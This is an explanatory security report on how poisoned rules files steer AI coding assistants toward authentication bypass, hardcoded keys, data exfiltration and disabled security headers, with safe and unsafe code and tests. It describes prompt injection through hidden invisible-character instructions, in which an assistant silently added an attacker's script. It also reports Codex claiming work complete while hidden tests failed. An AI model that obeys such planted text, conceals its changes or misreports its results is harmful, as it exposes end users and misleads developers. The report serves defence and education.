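# Security flaws that malicious rules files can cause in AI-generated code

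## Rules files and how they shape generated code

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write and edit source code. The developer types a request in ordinary English, such as "add a password-reset page", and the assistant opens the relevant files, changes them and explains what it did. Some assistants also run commands and tests by themselves, and people usually call those coding agents. Widely used assistants include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor.

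A rules file is a text file in the project folder that an AI coding assistant loads as standing instructions. Language models keep no memory from one session to the next, so the file saves developers from repeating the project's conventions every time. Common names are AGENTS.md (shared by many tools), CLAUDE.md (Claude Code), and .cursorrules or the .cursor/rules folder (Cursor). Researchers also call it a "memory file", "context file" or "instruction file". Because assistants treat the file as guidance from the project's owners, anyone who can edit it can influence the code the assistants write, including code that handles passwords, logins and private data.

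Most of the content in these files is mundane. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) analysed the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of about 6,000 popular projects. The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions of the project or references such as commands to run. Rules about code conventions appeared in 74.4% of projects, and rules about building and delivering the software in 72.6%. A sample rule in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* requires the agent to get confirmation before it adds a new production dependency. Another, in Cursor's *Rules*, requires the code to validate inputs at the edge of each service. A rule against validating those inputs would call for a well-known kind of security flaw in equally ordinary language. It could also blend in without a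 justification, because Zarzycki found that 74.0% of instructions give no reason.

### How the file reaches the model

A language model works only from the text in front of it, which developers call its context. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write an agent's starting input as a simple joining of texts:

$$I_0 = P_{sys} \oplus P_{sr} \oplus P_{user}$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, the vendor's instructions to the model. $P_{sr}$ is the text of the rules and any similar add-ons, $P_{user}$ is the developer's request, and $\oplus$ means putting one text after another. The agent then works in a loop. At each step it calls the model, carries out the action the model chose, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the result to the context. The project's code enters the context during this loop, so the rules are already there when the model first reads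 the code it has to change.

The tools differ in the details, and some of the differences matter for security.

| Tool | Files it loads | Where the text goes | When rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md in the working folder and the folders above it; files in subfolders when the agent reads something there | In a user message after the system prompt | The model may pick one arbitrarily |
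| Codex | One global file, then at most one per folder from the project root down to the working folder | Joined in that order, up to 32 KiB by default | The file nearest the working folder overrides, because it comes later |
| Cursor | .cursor/rules, AGENTS.md, team rules and user rules | At the start of the context | Team rules outrank project rules, which outrank user rules |

The Claude Code row is based on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which also describes imports. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so some of the instructions a model receives may be outside the file a person would think to open.

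Zarzycki notes that since 18 September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, so one file can now influence several competing assistants. Srikanth (2026) explains in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* that Codex also uses the rules in AGENTS.md when it reviews code, so a bad line there could reach both the agent that writes a change and the agent that inspects it.

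### How reliably agents follow the file

Vendors train their models to follow instructions, and a rules file consists largely of instructions. The developer's request also leaves many details open. "Add a password-reset page", for example, does not specify how long the reset link stays valid or whether the page should limit repeated attempts. If the rules file specifies such a detail, nothing in the request contradicts it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites one sign of this influence. In an earlier analysis by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the tools that a file named far more often than tools it left out.

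None of the vendors promises that models will follow rules files. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor rules*, a Cursor team member wrote that Cursor always sends the rules and has worked to make models follow them, but that models may still ignore them or follow them only in part.

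Voria and colleagues measured how often agents follow rules files in real projects. They took instructions from 621 versions of rules files, wrote automatic checks for those that leave a visible trace in code, and ran the checks on the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those files were in force. Across 2,053 instructions, average compliance was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where the instruction applied and 37.3% in none, with few in between. Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than those of Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but this may be because the three groups of files asked for different things. Average compliance with security instructions was 58.6%, but there were only 18 of them.

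These figures are rough. Half of the instructions were tested on three or fewer commits, and when the team checked a sample of its scripts by hand, 71.3% tested what they should have. A bigger limitation for judging the file's influence is that the study checked whether the code matched the instructions but didn't compare it with code written for the same commit without the file. An agent that would have used the same variable names anyway is still counted as following the instruction.

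*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared the work of four agents on small test projects with and without a 278-word rules file. Two of the rules unintentionally conflicted. One required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and the other told agents to do exactly what the task asked, which did not include adding such keys. Three agents followed the task, but Codex followed the idempotency rule, and its score on tests the agents could not see fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Codex's own tests still passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the work complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 came from four projects, so the rate means little. Still, a non-malicious file changed what one agent built, and the agent's report gave no sign of a problem.

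Because rules files are not enforced, the model may ignore a protective line as well as a malicious one. Claude Code does have controls that bind the agent whatever the model decides, such as permission settings that block a given command. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found that such controls could enforce between 4% and 16% of them without extra code, depending on how exact the match had to be. No built-in setting can enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because none of them reads the content of a commit. A team that has written this rule still depends on the model to follow it. Cursor advises its customers not to make AI guidance their only security control.

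### How common the files are

Zarzycki examined all 22,854 projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. The share rose with popularity, to 59.6% of the 89 most-starred projects, and ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Including the other rules file formats brings the total to 29.1%.

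*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites a much higher share of projects with rules files, 90.6%, but it covers only projects that already configure an agent tool. This is consistent with Zarzycki's count, since most popular projects have no rules file yet, but those that set up an agent nearly always write one.

Most rules files contain nothing about security. Zarzycki used a language model to label the files, and it found security content in 41.8% of them. Comparison with human labels showed that the model applied its labels too freely, and the corrected estimate is 28%, with a plausible range of 22% to 33%. An earlier study of 2,303 files, which Yan cites, found 14.8%. Security instructions are also a small share of what the files contain. Of the 6,552 checkable instructions that Voria and colleagues collected, 99 concerned security. In most projects, then,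 a planted line that loosened a login check would probably not contradict any existing rule.

### What the attacker controls

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) sets out a threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker places or alters the project's rules file before the session starts, and a developer then asks an agent to complete an ordinary task. The attacker cannot change the developer's request, the rest of the project, the model, the agent's settings or the tests. Security researchers call an instruction "injected" when it sits in text the assistant reads but the user never gave it.

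Code that fails its tests draws attention at once, so the attacker wants code that works but is insecure, and has a reason to phrase the guidance as normal engineering advice. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacker knew in advance which type of flaw the task invited, and the planted file was the only rules file in the project. They acknowledge that having only one file favours the attacker, since a real project may have other rules and several people who edit them. They leave open whether the developer would notice the file.

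An attacker has several ways to get text into that position.

- **Shared rules and templates.** Developers copy rules from public collections and start projects from ready-made templates that may already contain a rules file. Cursor can import and sync rules from any GitHub repository the user can open, which makes that repository's owner part of the project's security. Pillar Security, a security company, demonstrated an attack on Cursor and Copilot through poisoned rules files. Verbatim copying is fairly rare among popular projects: Zarzycki found that 3.4% share a paragraph with the files of at least two other owners.
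- **Pull requests.** A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the maintainers can accept or refuse. They usually judge it from the diff, a view that shows only the added and removed lines. Outsiders can send pull requests to most open-source projects, and Yang and colleagues found that over 70% of the ones that touched rules files got no substantive review.
- **Compromised dependencies.** Modern software pulls in packages that other people wrote, and a package can run code on the developer's machine that edits the rules file. Some respectable tools already write to these files. Zarzycki found a block from the development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, in 44 projects, so an edit that nobody on the team made is not suspicious in itself.
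- **Insiders and stolen accounts.** Someone with permission to change the project can change the file directly.

### Flawed code and harmful commands

Accounts of attacks on coding assistants often mix two kinds of harm. This report covers the first, in which the assistant writes flawed code, the developer accepts it, and the flaw reaches the software's users. Examples include login checks that anyone can skip and passwords written into the program. In the second, the agent runs a harmful command on the developer's machine during the session, and the developer is the victim.

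Zhu and colleagues studied attacks that hide a malicious script in a project's configuration or test files. An attack succeeded if the agent ran the script and a planted secret reached a server that the researchers controlled. With Codex, attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, and in 8.6% when the developer asked it to fix a bug. These rates measure how often the agent carried out harmful commands, not how often it would write insecure code such as a flawed login page.

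The defences also differ. A permission prompt or a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, can stop a command but can't detect that a function lacks a check. Yan gives the example of a rule against `eval()`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. No built-in control in Claude Code covers this rule, so a team needs a separate code scanner.

Data theft can result from a harmful command, as when an agent uploads the developer's keys during a session. It can also result from flawed code, as when an agent writes a feature that quietly sends customers' records to an outside address. In that case, the leak starts only when the software goes live. Santos de Moura and colleagues separate the two cases by measuring only the code their agents produced.

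Researchers usually classify flawed code using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that numbers each type of software flaw. CWE-125, for example, is reading memory past the end of the intended data. Because assistants write insecure code even without an attacker, researchers also need a baseline, the result of the same task without the malicious instruction.

The baseline affects how to interpret an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. In the experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the baseline is practically zero because no normal bug fix sends a planted secret to a stranger's server, so the rate can be read on its own. But assistants can write flawed code even without a malicious rules file. Suppose an assistant writes an insecure login page in 46% of attempts with a malicious rules file and in 40% without one. Counting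 only the first group would give an attack success rate of 46%, although the file raised the rate by only 6 percentage points.

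## The four kinds of flaw, and what each looks like in code

An insecure line of code looks the same whether it came from a malicious rules file, a hurried developer or a model repeating a bad habit from its training data. Software with any of the four flaws also works normally for honest users, so it passes tests that only check whether features work. Exposing the flaw usually takes a test that attempts something the program should refuse. A small Python website built with the Flask web framework is enough to show all four flaws.

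### Authentication bypass

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. A website does this when a user logs in, and then needs a way to recognise the same user on every later request. Many sites use a JSON Web Token, a short text that the server issues at login and the browser sends back each time. The server signs the token so that it can detect tampering, as OWASP's *JSON Web Token Cheat Sheet for Java* explains. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security.)

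A token has three parts. The header names the signing method, the payload holds facts such as the user's name and the token's expiry time, and the signature protects both. The header and payload are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds a token can read it and write an altered copy. With HS256, a common signing method, the signature is

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{header}.\text{payload})$$

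HMAC combines a secret key $k$ with a text to produce a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one letter of the payload changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the new one without $k$. The server recomputes $s$ for each token it receives and rejects the token if the result differs.

All of the protection rests on that comparison, and a programmer can switch it off with one option. In PyJWT, a Python library for these tokens, the difference looks like this:

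```python
# Unsafe: reads the payload and ignores the signature
claims = jwt.decode(token, options={"verify_signature": False})

# Safe: raises an error if the signature does not match
claims = jwt.decode(token, SIGNING_KEY, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

PyJWT verifies signatures by default, according to its *API Reference*, so the unsafe version has to turn the check off explicitly. Doing so also turns off the checks on a token's expiry time, issuer and intended audience, unless the programmer sets them separately. Changing one word can therefore make the program accept altered tokens, expired tokens and tokens meant for another service.

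This flaw is listed as *CWE-347* in the CWE list, which the non-profit MITRE maintains. The entry covers software that does not verify a signature or verifies it incorrectly, and the listed consequences include taking on another user's identity. An attacker would open an ordinary account, log in, replace the user name in the token's payload with an administrator's and send the token back with its old signature. The server would then accept the new name.

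Incorrect verification is harder to spot than missing verification. The IETF, the internet standards body, describes two attacks that work by rewriting the token's header. The first changes the signing method to "none", which makes some libraries accept the token without checking it. The second targets RS256, a method in which a private key signs and a public key verifies. The attacker changes the header to HS256, where a single key does both, and signs the token with the public key, which is not secret. A library that uses the method named in the header then verifies the token with the same public key and accepts it. This is why the safe line above fixes the method with `algorithms=["HS256"]`, although the argument looks unnecessary to a reader who doesn't know about these attacks.

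Code sometimes reads a token without checking it because something else has already verified it. Large systems often have a gateway, a server that checks every request before passing it to the application. Code Pathfinder's *Unverified JWT Decode*, the documentation for an automatic code check, accepts the unsafe line only for reading a token that has already been verified, for example to log the user's name. Even then, it recommends passing along the verified contents instead of decoding the token again. The unsafe option is also easy to find, since PyJWT's *Usage Examples* shows it with a warning. A reviewer who sees the unsafe line in a proposed change can't tell from that line whether a gateway exists.

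Authentication can also fail because a page never asks for a login. MITRE's *CWE-306* covers missing authentication for a function that needs a proven identity. Its advice is to sort the parts of the software by who may use them and to run logins through one central check. In Flask, such a check can run before every request:

```python
# Safe: strangers can reach only these two pages
PUBLIC_PAGES = {"login", "health_check"}

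# Unsafe: anyone can download all orders
PUBLIC_PAGES = {"login", "health_check", "export_orders"}

@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint not in PUBLIC_PAGES and not current_user():
        abort(401)
```

In projects with a central login check, pages require a login by default, and the flaw is an extra word in the list of exceptions. In projects where each page has its own login check, the flaw is a missing line, which is harder to notice in a diff than an added one.

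According to MITRE, an attacker gains the privileges of the exposed function, which might mean reading one table or administering the whole system. When the omission is innocent, the developer has usually assumed that only the right people can reach the page. For example, a monitoring program needs a health page or a nightly job needs the order export, and both run on a private network. Then the company moves its systems to the cloud and loses the network's protection. MITRE describes a 2021 case in which a researcher found 86 cloud storage areas open without authentication on a site that held data for US municipalities. They exposed 1.6 million files, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences.

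Tests that log in a valid user and look at the page will pass with either flaw. The following two will not:

```python
def test_refuses_request_without_token(client):
    assert client.get("/orders/export").status_code == 401

def test_refuses_token_signed_with_wrong_key(client):
    forged = jwt.encode({"sub": "admin"}, "k" * 32, algorithm="HS256")
    reply = client.get("/orders/export",
                       headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + forged})
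    assert reply.status_code == 401
```

The number 401 is the web's standard code for a request that lacks a valid login. A project needs both tests because the one without a token catches the open page but misses the ignored signature. With no token to read, the decoding function raises an error, so the server refuses the request and appears to be working. The test with a forged token catches the ignored signature. A third test, with a correctly signed but expired token, would show whether the server still checks expiry dates.

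A project can extend the first test to every page by getting the list of pages from the framework and requesting each one without a token. The test should have its own list of public pages. If it imports `PUBLIC_PAGES` from the application, the line that makes the order export public also exempts it from the test.

MITRE rates the effectiveness of static analysis, the automatic search of source code for flaws, as high for signatures that the code fails to check (CWE-347) but limited for pages that lack a necessary login (CWE-306). Static analysis tools have trouble recognising login code that a team wrote for itself, and a tool that reports every page without a login will raise false alarms because some pages ought to be public.

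### Hardcoded credentials

A hardcoded credential is a password, key or signing secret written directly into a program's code. MITRE's general entry for this flaw is CWE-798, with narrower entries for passwords (CWE-259) and cryptographic keys (CWE-321). The credential may control access to the program itself, such as an administrator password that is the same on every copy of a device, or the program may use it to access something else, such as a database or a payment service. Anyone who can read the program can read the credential.

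The version that matters most for logins involves the signing key $k$. Server programs normally read such secrets from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. The code then contains only the name of the secret:

```python
# Unsafe: uses a known value if nobody has set the variable
SIGNING_KEY = os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "changeme")

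# Safe: the program stops if nobody has set the variable
SIGNING_KEY = os.environ["SIGNING_KEY"]
```

The unsafe line looks safe because it reads the key from the environment. The flaw is the second value, known as a fallback or default, which the program uses if whoever installs it forgets to set `SIGNING_KEY`. The program then starts normally and signs every login token with the word "changeme", whereas with the safe line it would fail at once with an error that names the missing variable.

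HS256 uses the same key to create signatures and to check them, so anyone who knows the key can do both. Two lines are enough to show the consequence:

```python
forged = jwt.encode({"sub": "admin"}, "changeme", algorithm="HS256")
jwt.decode(forged, SIGNING_KEY, algorithms=["HS256"])   # accepted
```

The second line is the safe form of the check from the previous flaw. It computes the signature and correctly finds that it matches the token's. The attacker needs no password or account, and the server's logs show an ordinary visit by the administrator. The tests for authentication bypass don't catch the flaw either, because the server still refuses requests with no token and tokens signed with another key.

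If the project is open source, the attacker can look the value up. MITRE adds that a credential built into a product is the same in every installation, so an attacker who finds it once can get into all of them, which makes worms possible. Its example is Stuxnet, a worm that used a hardcoded password in an industrial control system to get into the database behind it.

An attacker who can't see the code may still guess the key. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, explains that the attacker needs only one valid token. They try candidate keys on their own computer until the signature matches, so the failed attempts never reach the server. There are $26^8$, or about 209 billion, combinations of eight lower-case letters, so a computer making a billion guesses a second would find a random eight-letter key in three and a half minutes at most. It would find an ordinary word much sooner,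 because attackers start with lists of common words. A key of 32 random bytes has $2^{256}$ possible values, about $10^{77}$, which is far too many to try.

By default, PyJWT only warns about short keys and continues, but a project can turn the warning into an error with one setting. PentesterLab recommends a check that stops the program if the secret is shorter than 32 characters. That check would catch "changeme", but a long fallback value in the code would pass even though anyone who can read the code can see it.

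Developers have good reasons to write fallback values. A newcomer can run the project without first learning which variables to set, and automatic tests need no setup. Examples in documentation use simple values because they are easy to follow, and the ones in PyJWT's *Usage Examples* sign their tokens with the word "secret". A fallback is harmless as long as the live server has a proper key, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the line is an actual hole. But the fallback also removes the error that would have prompted someone to set the key.

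Tools that search for leaked secrets can miss a plain word like "changeme". Many look for known formats, such as the recognisable prefix and fixed length of keys from cloud and payment companies. Others look for strings that seem random. A plain word has neither property, and a program contains thousands of words in quotation marks. Static analysis can instead check how the program uses the value. A rule that reports any text constant that ends up as a signing key will find "changeme" as easily as a random string. MITRE rates source code analysers highly for detecting hardcoded credentials in general, but says experts disagree about how well automated methods detect those that guard a program's own login.

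The most direct test starts the program without the variable and expects a failure. In this one, `settings` is the file that contains the line in question:

```python
def test_refuses_to_start_without_key(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.delenv("SIGNING_KEY", raising=False)
    with pytest.raises(KeyError):
        importlib.reload(settings)
```

Existing tests often run on machines where nobody has set the variable, so they pass with the unsafe line and fail with the safe one until someone supplies a test key. A coding agent that treats passing tests as its goal could add the fallback without any malicious instruction.

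Some programs use credentials, such as a database password, to reach other services. Moving the password out of the code and into a configuration file is not enough if the file stores it as readable text, which MITRE counts as a form of the same flaw. Deleting the password from the latest version of a project does not help much because version control keeps the old versions, so the owner has to replace it with a new one.

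### Code that sends data out

Exfiltration has no CWE number because the list classifies weaknesses, and exfiltration is something an attacker achieves. Several entries describe code that makes it possible. CWE-201 covers sensitive information in data that a program sends, CWE-829 covers including code from a source outside the project's control, and CWE-506 covers deliberately malicious code inside a product. Examples include an error report that contains sensitive information, an outside script on a web page and a substituted package.

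Most websites send a report to an error-tracking service when something goes wrong, so that developers can find the cause. The report needs some context, and the question is how much:

```python
# Unsafe: sends every environment variable, including secrets
def report_error(exc):
    requests.post(ERROR_URL, json={"error": type(exc).__name__,
                                   "environment": dict(os.environ)})

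# Safe: sends two named facts
def report_error(exc):
    requests.post(ERROR_URL, json={"error": type(exc).__name__,
                                   "release": RELEASE})
```

Careful teams keep the signing key, the database password and the keys for outside services in the environment instead of the code. One line that includes the environment in an error report can therefore expose all of those credentials. The recipient can use the signing key to forge logins, as described above, or may be able to use the database password to reach the data directly.

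The address in `ERROR_URL` determines who receives the secrets. If it belongs to the team's usual error-tracking company, the secrets end up in a third party's records, where many people may be able to see them, which is a serious mistake but not yet a theft. If it belongs to an attacker, every error sends the attacker another copy, though the rest of the program can be identical in both cases.

A developer could have good reasons to write the unsafe version. Many errors come from wrong settings, so a dump of the environment is useful when a program works on one machine and fails on another. Debugging is also a common excuse for loosening other protections. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows code on GitHub that skips certificate verification, the check that a server is the one it claims to be, so that the program can talk to a test server.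 If such code stays in use, it can send data to an impostor even when the address is right. The paper's GitHub search for text that combined such a setting with a stated preference and a mention of debugging or testing returned about 24,300 results. Many may be duplicates or irrelevant, so the paper presents the number only as a sign that the combination occurs.

A test for the error report can plant a marker value in the environment and look for it in whatever the program sends:

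```python
def test_error_report_contains_no_secrets(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setenv("TEST_MARKER", "marker-7f3a")
    sent = capture_request(report_error, ValueError("test"))
    assert "marker-7f3a" not in sent.body
    assert sent.host in APPROVED_HOSTS
```

`capture_request` stands for a helper function that runs the code, intercepts the outgoing message and returns it. The first assertion checks the message's contents, and the second checks its destination.

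An outside script sends data from the visitor's browser instead of the server. The code is a single line of HTML, the language of web pages:

```html
<!-- Unsafe: the owner of the other site can change this script at any time -->
<script src="https://stats.example.net/s.js"></script>

<!-- Safer: the site serves its own reviewed copy -->
<script src="/static/stats.js"></script>
```

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, got an assistant to add this kind of line to a simple page. Honest developers also use such lines to add visitor statistics, maps, videos and payment buttons, so the line alone doesn't prove an attack. Teams that need the outside copy can use Subresource Integrity, one of the protections covered in Mozilla's *web security* guidelines for its own sites. The developer puts a fingerprint of the file in the script tag, and the browser won't run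 the file if it has changed. This guards against later changes to a good script, but not against a script that was already malicious when the developer or the assistant computed the fingerprint.

Package substitution works through the list of packages that a project installs. In Python this is often a file named requirements.txt:

```text
# Safe: the package the team chose, at a fixed version
examplepay==4.2.1

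# Unsafe: a different package with a similar name
examplepay-client==4.2.1
```

Suppose the second package belongs to an attacker and is a copy of the first with a few lines added. The program's features still work and its tests still pass, but the added lines run as part of the program, with access to its environment variables, database connection and users' data. Pinning the version number does not help, because it only pins a version of the attacker's package. Replacing a package can also have an ordinary explanation. The original author may have stopped maintaining it, or a company may keep its own corrected copy under a new name.

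General-purpose tools have trouble detecting each of the three cases because programs normally send data to other computers and install packages. Whether `stats.example.net` is a legitimate destination depends on the project, and so does the choice between `examplepay` and `examplepay-client`. A project can record these decisions in a written list of approved destinations and dependencies. A reviewer or an automatic check can then compare each address or package against the list rather than judge whether it looks malicious. If it isn't listed, a person has to decide whether to approve it, and the decision appears as a single line in the proposed change that adds it.

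An automatic test can compare the installed packages with the same list. A firewall can block the server's outgoing connections to any address not on the list, including connections made by code that no reviewer has read. A test can also open each page in an automated browser and fail if the browser contacts an unlisted host. The list works as a safeguard only if the coding assistant can't approve its own additions. Otherwise, the assistant could add a package, add it to the list, and pass the check without anyone deciding to allow it.

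A list of approved host names can't show whether data is going to the team's account or a stranger's, because an approved error-tracking service may have thousands of customers who all use the same address. The list should therefore also record which account the program uses and what data each destination may receive.

### Disabled security headers

A web server sends lines of information called response headers before the page itself, and some of them turn on protections in the visitor's browser. The CWE number depends on the header. Tools usually file a missing Content-Security-Policy under CWE-693, the general entry for failed protection mechanisms. Missing frame protection is CWE-1021, sending sensitive data without encryption is CWE-319, and overly permissive cross-origin settings are CWE-942.

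| Setting | What the browser does | What becomes possible if the setting is missing or too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Content-Security-Policy | Loads scripts and other resources only from sources the site has listed | Any script that gets into the page will run |
| Strict-Transport-Security | Uses only encrypted connections to the site | Someone on the same network can intercept a visit that starts unencrypted |
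| Frame protection (the `frame-ancestors` rule or X-Frame-Options) | Refuses to show the site inside other sites' pages | Another site can trick visitors into clicking things they did not mean to |
| Cross-origin settings | Lets scripts on other sites read the server's answers only if the server permits it | Other sites can read a logged-in visitor's data |

In Flask, one function can add the first three to every response:

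```python
# Safe
@app.after_request
def add_security_headers(response):
    response.headers["Content-Security-Policy"] = \
        "script-src 'self'; frame-ancestors 'none'"
    response.headers["Strict-Transport-Security"] = \
        "max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains"
    response.headers["X-Frame-Options"] = "DENY"
    return response

# Unsafe: the same application without this function
```

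The unsafe version has no bad line to find. Its pages look the same to a visitor, and they may even load more reliably.

OpenSSF's *Content Security Policy (CSP)* describes a policy as a series of instructions that restrict what a site's code may do, a definition it takes from MDN, a reference work for web developers. The main purpose is to limit the damage from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script into someone else's page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the draft of the standard, describes the policy as defence in depth, a second barrier for when the first one fails. Removing the policy helps an attacker only if a hostile script also gets into the page, for example because the same malicious rules file contained an instruction to add one.

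Strict-Transport-Security protects against someone who controls the network. MDN's *Strict-Transport-Security header* gives the example of a traveller who connects to free airport Wi-Fi that is really running on an attacker's laptop, then opens a site's login page at an unencrypted http address. If the browser has seen the header on an earlier visit, it automatically switches to an encrypted connection. The attacker's fake server can't present a valid certificate, so the browser shows an error that the traveller can't click past. Without the header, the first request would go out unencrypted, and the attacker could answer with a copy of the login page.

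The effect of disabling this header depends on how someone does it. The value `max-age=31536000` makes the browser store the rule for one year, given in seconds. According to MDN, if the server stops sending the header, browsers that have already stored the rule keep applying it until the time runs out. Only new visitors lose protection at first. If the server sends `max-age=0`, each browser deletes the rule on its next encrypted visit. A test that only checks whether the header is present would miss the more damaging `max-age=0` version.

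Frame protection prevents clickjacking. web.dev's *same origin policy* guide explains that in this attack, another website shows the real site inside a frame and puts invisible buttons over it, so visitors think they are using the real site while their clicks do something else. Either `frame-ancestors` or X-Frame-Options blocks this, and sending both also covers old browsers.

Cross-origin settings work in the opposite direction from the other three, since the safe state is to have none. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, as CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy* sets out in the University of California, Berkeley's textbook on computer security. Browsers normally stop a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. A server can relax this for partner sites by naming them in a header:

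```python
# Unsafe: permits whichever site is asking
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = request.headers.get("Origin", "")
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"

# Safe: permits one named site
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = "https://app.example.com"
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"
```

The second header in each pair allows requests that carry the visitor's login cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for a site and returns with each request. With the unsafe version, any website that a logged-in customer visits could request the customer's account page and read the response, if the login cookie is of a type that browsers send with requests from other sites. Developers write the unsafe version because browsers reject the simpler setting, `*` for all sites, when cookies are involved, and echoing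 the requesting site's name gets rid of the error.

The other headers also cause problems for developers, which explains many innocent omissions. A policy that allows only the site's own script files also blocks scripts written directly into a page, so an older site may stop working when someone turns the policy on. Strict-Transport-Security applies to every port of a host, so sending it from a test machine may make other, unencrypted test programs on that machine unreachable. An application with no security headers in its code may also be well protected, because the headers can be set elsewhere. CodePath, a non-profit that teaches programming, notes that a site can set its policy either in the application or in the web server's configuration.

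For this reason the test has to look at what the server actually sends, preferably the server that customers use:

```python
def test_security_headers():
    headers = requests.get("https://shop.example/account").headers
    assert headers.get("Content-Security-Policy") == \
        "script-src 'self'; frame-ancestors 'none'"
    assert headers.get("Strict-Transport-Security") == \
        "max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains"
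```

The test compares exact values because a header can be present but useless. Under the W3C standard, if a policy has the same rule twice, the browser ignores the second copy, so a strict rule after a loose one has no effect. The standard also defines a variant of the header, Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only, which makes the browser report violations without blocking them. Teams use it legitimately to try out a policy before enforcing it, and a change from one name to the other is easy to miss in a diff. OWASP's *Content Security Policy Cheat Sheet* recommends sending the policy with all responses, not only the front page, so a thorough test would also request error pages and the login page.

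### One page, with and without a policy

Suppose that an online shop has an account page where customers can see their orders and change their password. An assistant has added a script from another site, `stats.example.net`:

```html
<h1>Your account</h1>
<p>Dana Reyes, 14 Mill Lane. 3 orders.</p>
<form action="/password" method="post">
  <input type="password" name="new_password">
</form>
<script src="/static/account.js"></script>
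<script src="https://stats.example.net/s.js"></script>
```

In the first case, the server sends this header with the page:

```text
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'
```

The keyword `'self'` stands for the page's own origin, here `https://shop.example`. The browser loads the first script because its origin matches the policy. The second script comes from a different origin, so the browser doesn't request it, and the script can't read anything on the page. At most, the customer may notice that a feature is missing. If the site has set up reporting, the browser also notifies it of the blocked script, which may be how the developers first learn that the line exists.

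In the second case, the header is missing. As web.dev's *Content security policy* guide explains, browsers run any code that a page requests, whatever its source. The browser can't tell a statistics script that the shop wanted from one that an attacker planted. A script also has the origin of the page that loads it, not of the site it came from, so the browser gives `s.js` the same access as the shop's own scripts, even though it came from `stats.example.net`.

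| Data | Can the outside script read it without a policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name, address and orders on the page | Yes | The script has the page's origin |
| A new password, as the customer types it | Yes | The form is part of the page |
| The login cookie, without extra protection | Yes | Scripts can read the cookies of their own site |
| The login cookie, with the `HttpOnly` setting | No, but the script can still use it | The browser hides the cookie from scripts but attaches it to their requests |
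| The customer's other pages in the shop | Yes | The script can request them and read the answers |
| A card number typed into a payment company's frame | No | A frame has the origin of the site it came from |
| The customer's email in another browser tab | No | It belongs to a different origin |
| The shop's environment variables | No | They stay on the server, unless a page displays them |

After reading the data, the script can send it to any address. Chrome for Developers' *Content Security Policy* guide calls a successful injection of code "pretty much game over" for the user's session data. As the cookie rows show, the damage is hard to limit afterwards. The `HttpOnly` setting stops the script from stealing the login cookie and using it elsewhere, but while the page is open the script can still act as the customer, for example by requesting the order history or changing the delivery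 address.

An assistant that adds the outside script may find that the policy blocks it, and fix this by adding `https://stats.example.net` to the policy. The header is then still present and still blocks scripts from other sites, but it allows this one. A developer who wanted the statistics would make the same change. Someone therefore needs to check the policy against the list of approved destinations, or a test needs to compare exact values, as above, so that it fails when the policy changes.

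A substituted package can also get past `script-src 'self'`. Websites commonly combine the packages they use into one file and serve it themselves, so an attacker's code could end up inside `/static/account.js`, which comes from the shop's own origin. A broader policy, `default-src 'self'`, gives some protection because it also restricts where scripts can send background requests. The malicious code would run and could read everything in the table that the outside script could, but the browser would block direct attempts to send the data to an attacker's server. The code could still get the data out in other ways, such as by redirecting the visitor to an address that contains it.

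## Demonstrations and reported attacks

In March 2025 Pillar Security published a demonstration in which a poisoned rules file made two coding assistants add an extra script like the one on the shop's account page. Other companies have since demonstrated attacks through rules files, and in 2026 researchers found rules files that real attackers had planted.

### A hidden instruction and one script tag

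Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on HTML but also contained instructions in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent for a simple page written only in HTML, it added a script tag that loaded code from a site under the attacker's control, and its reply didn't mention the tag. Karliner includes a video of the same sequence in GitHub Copilot.

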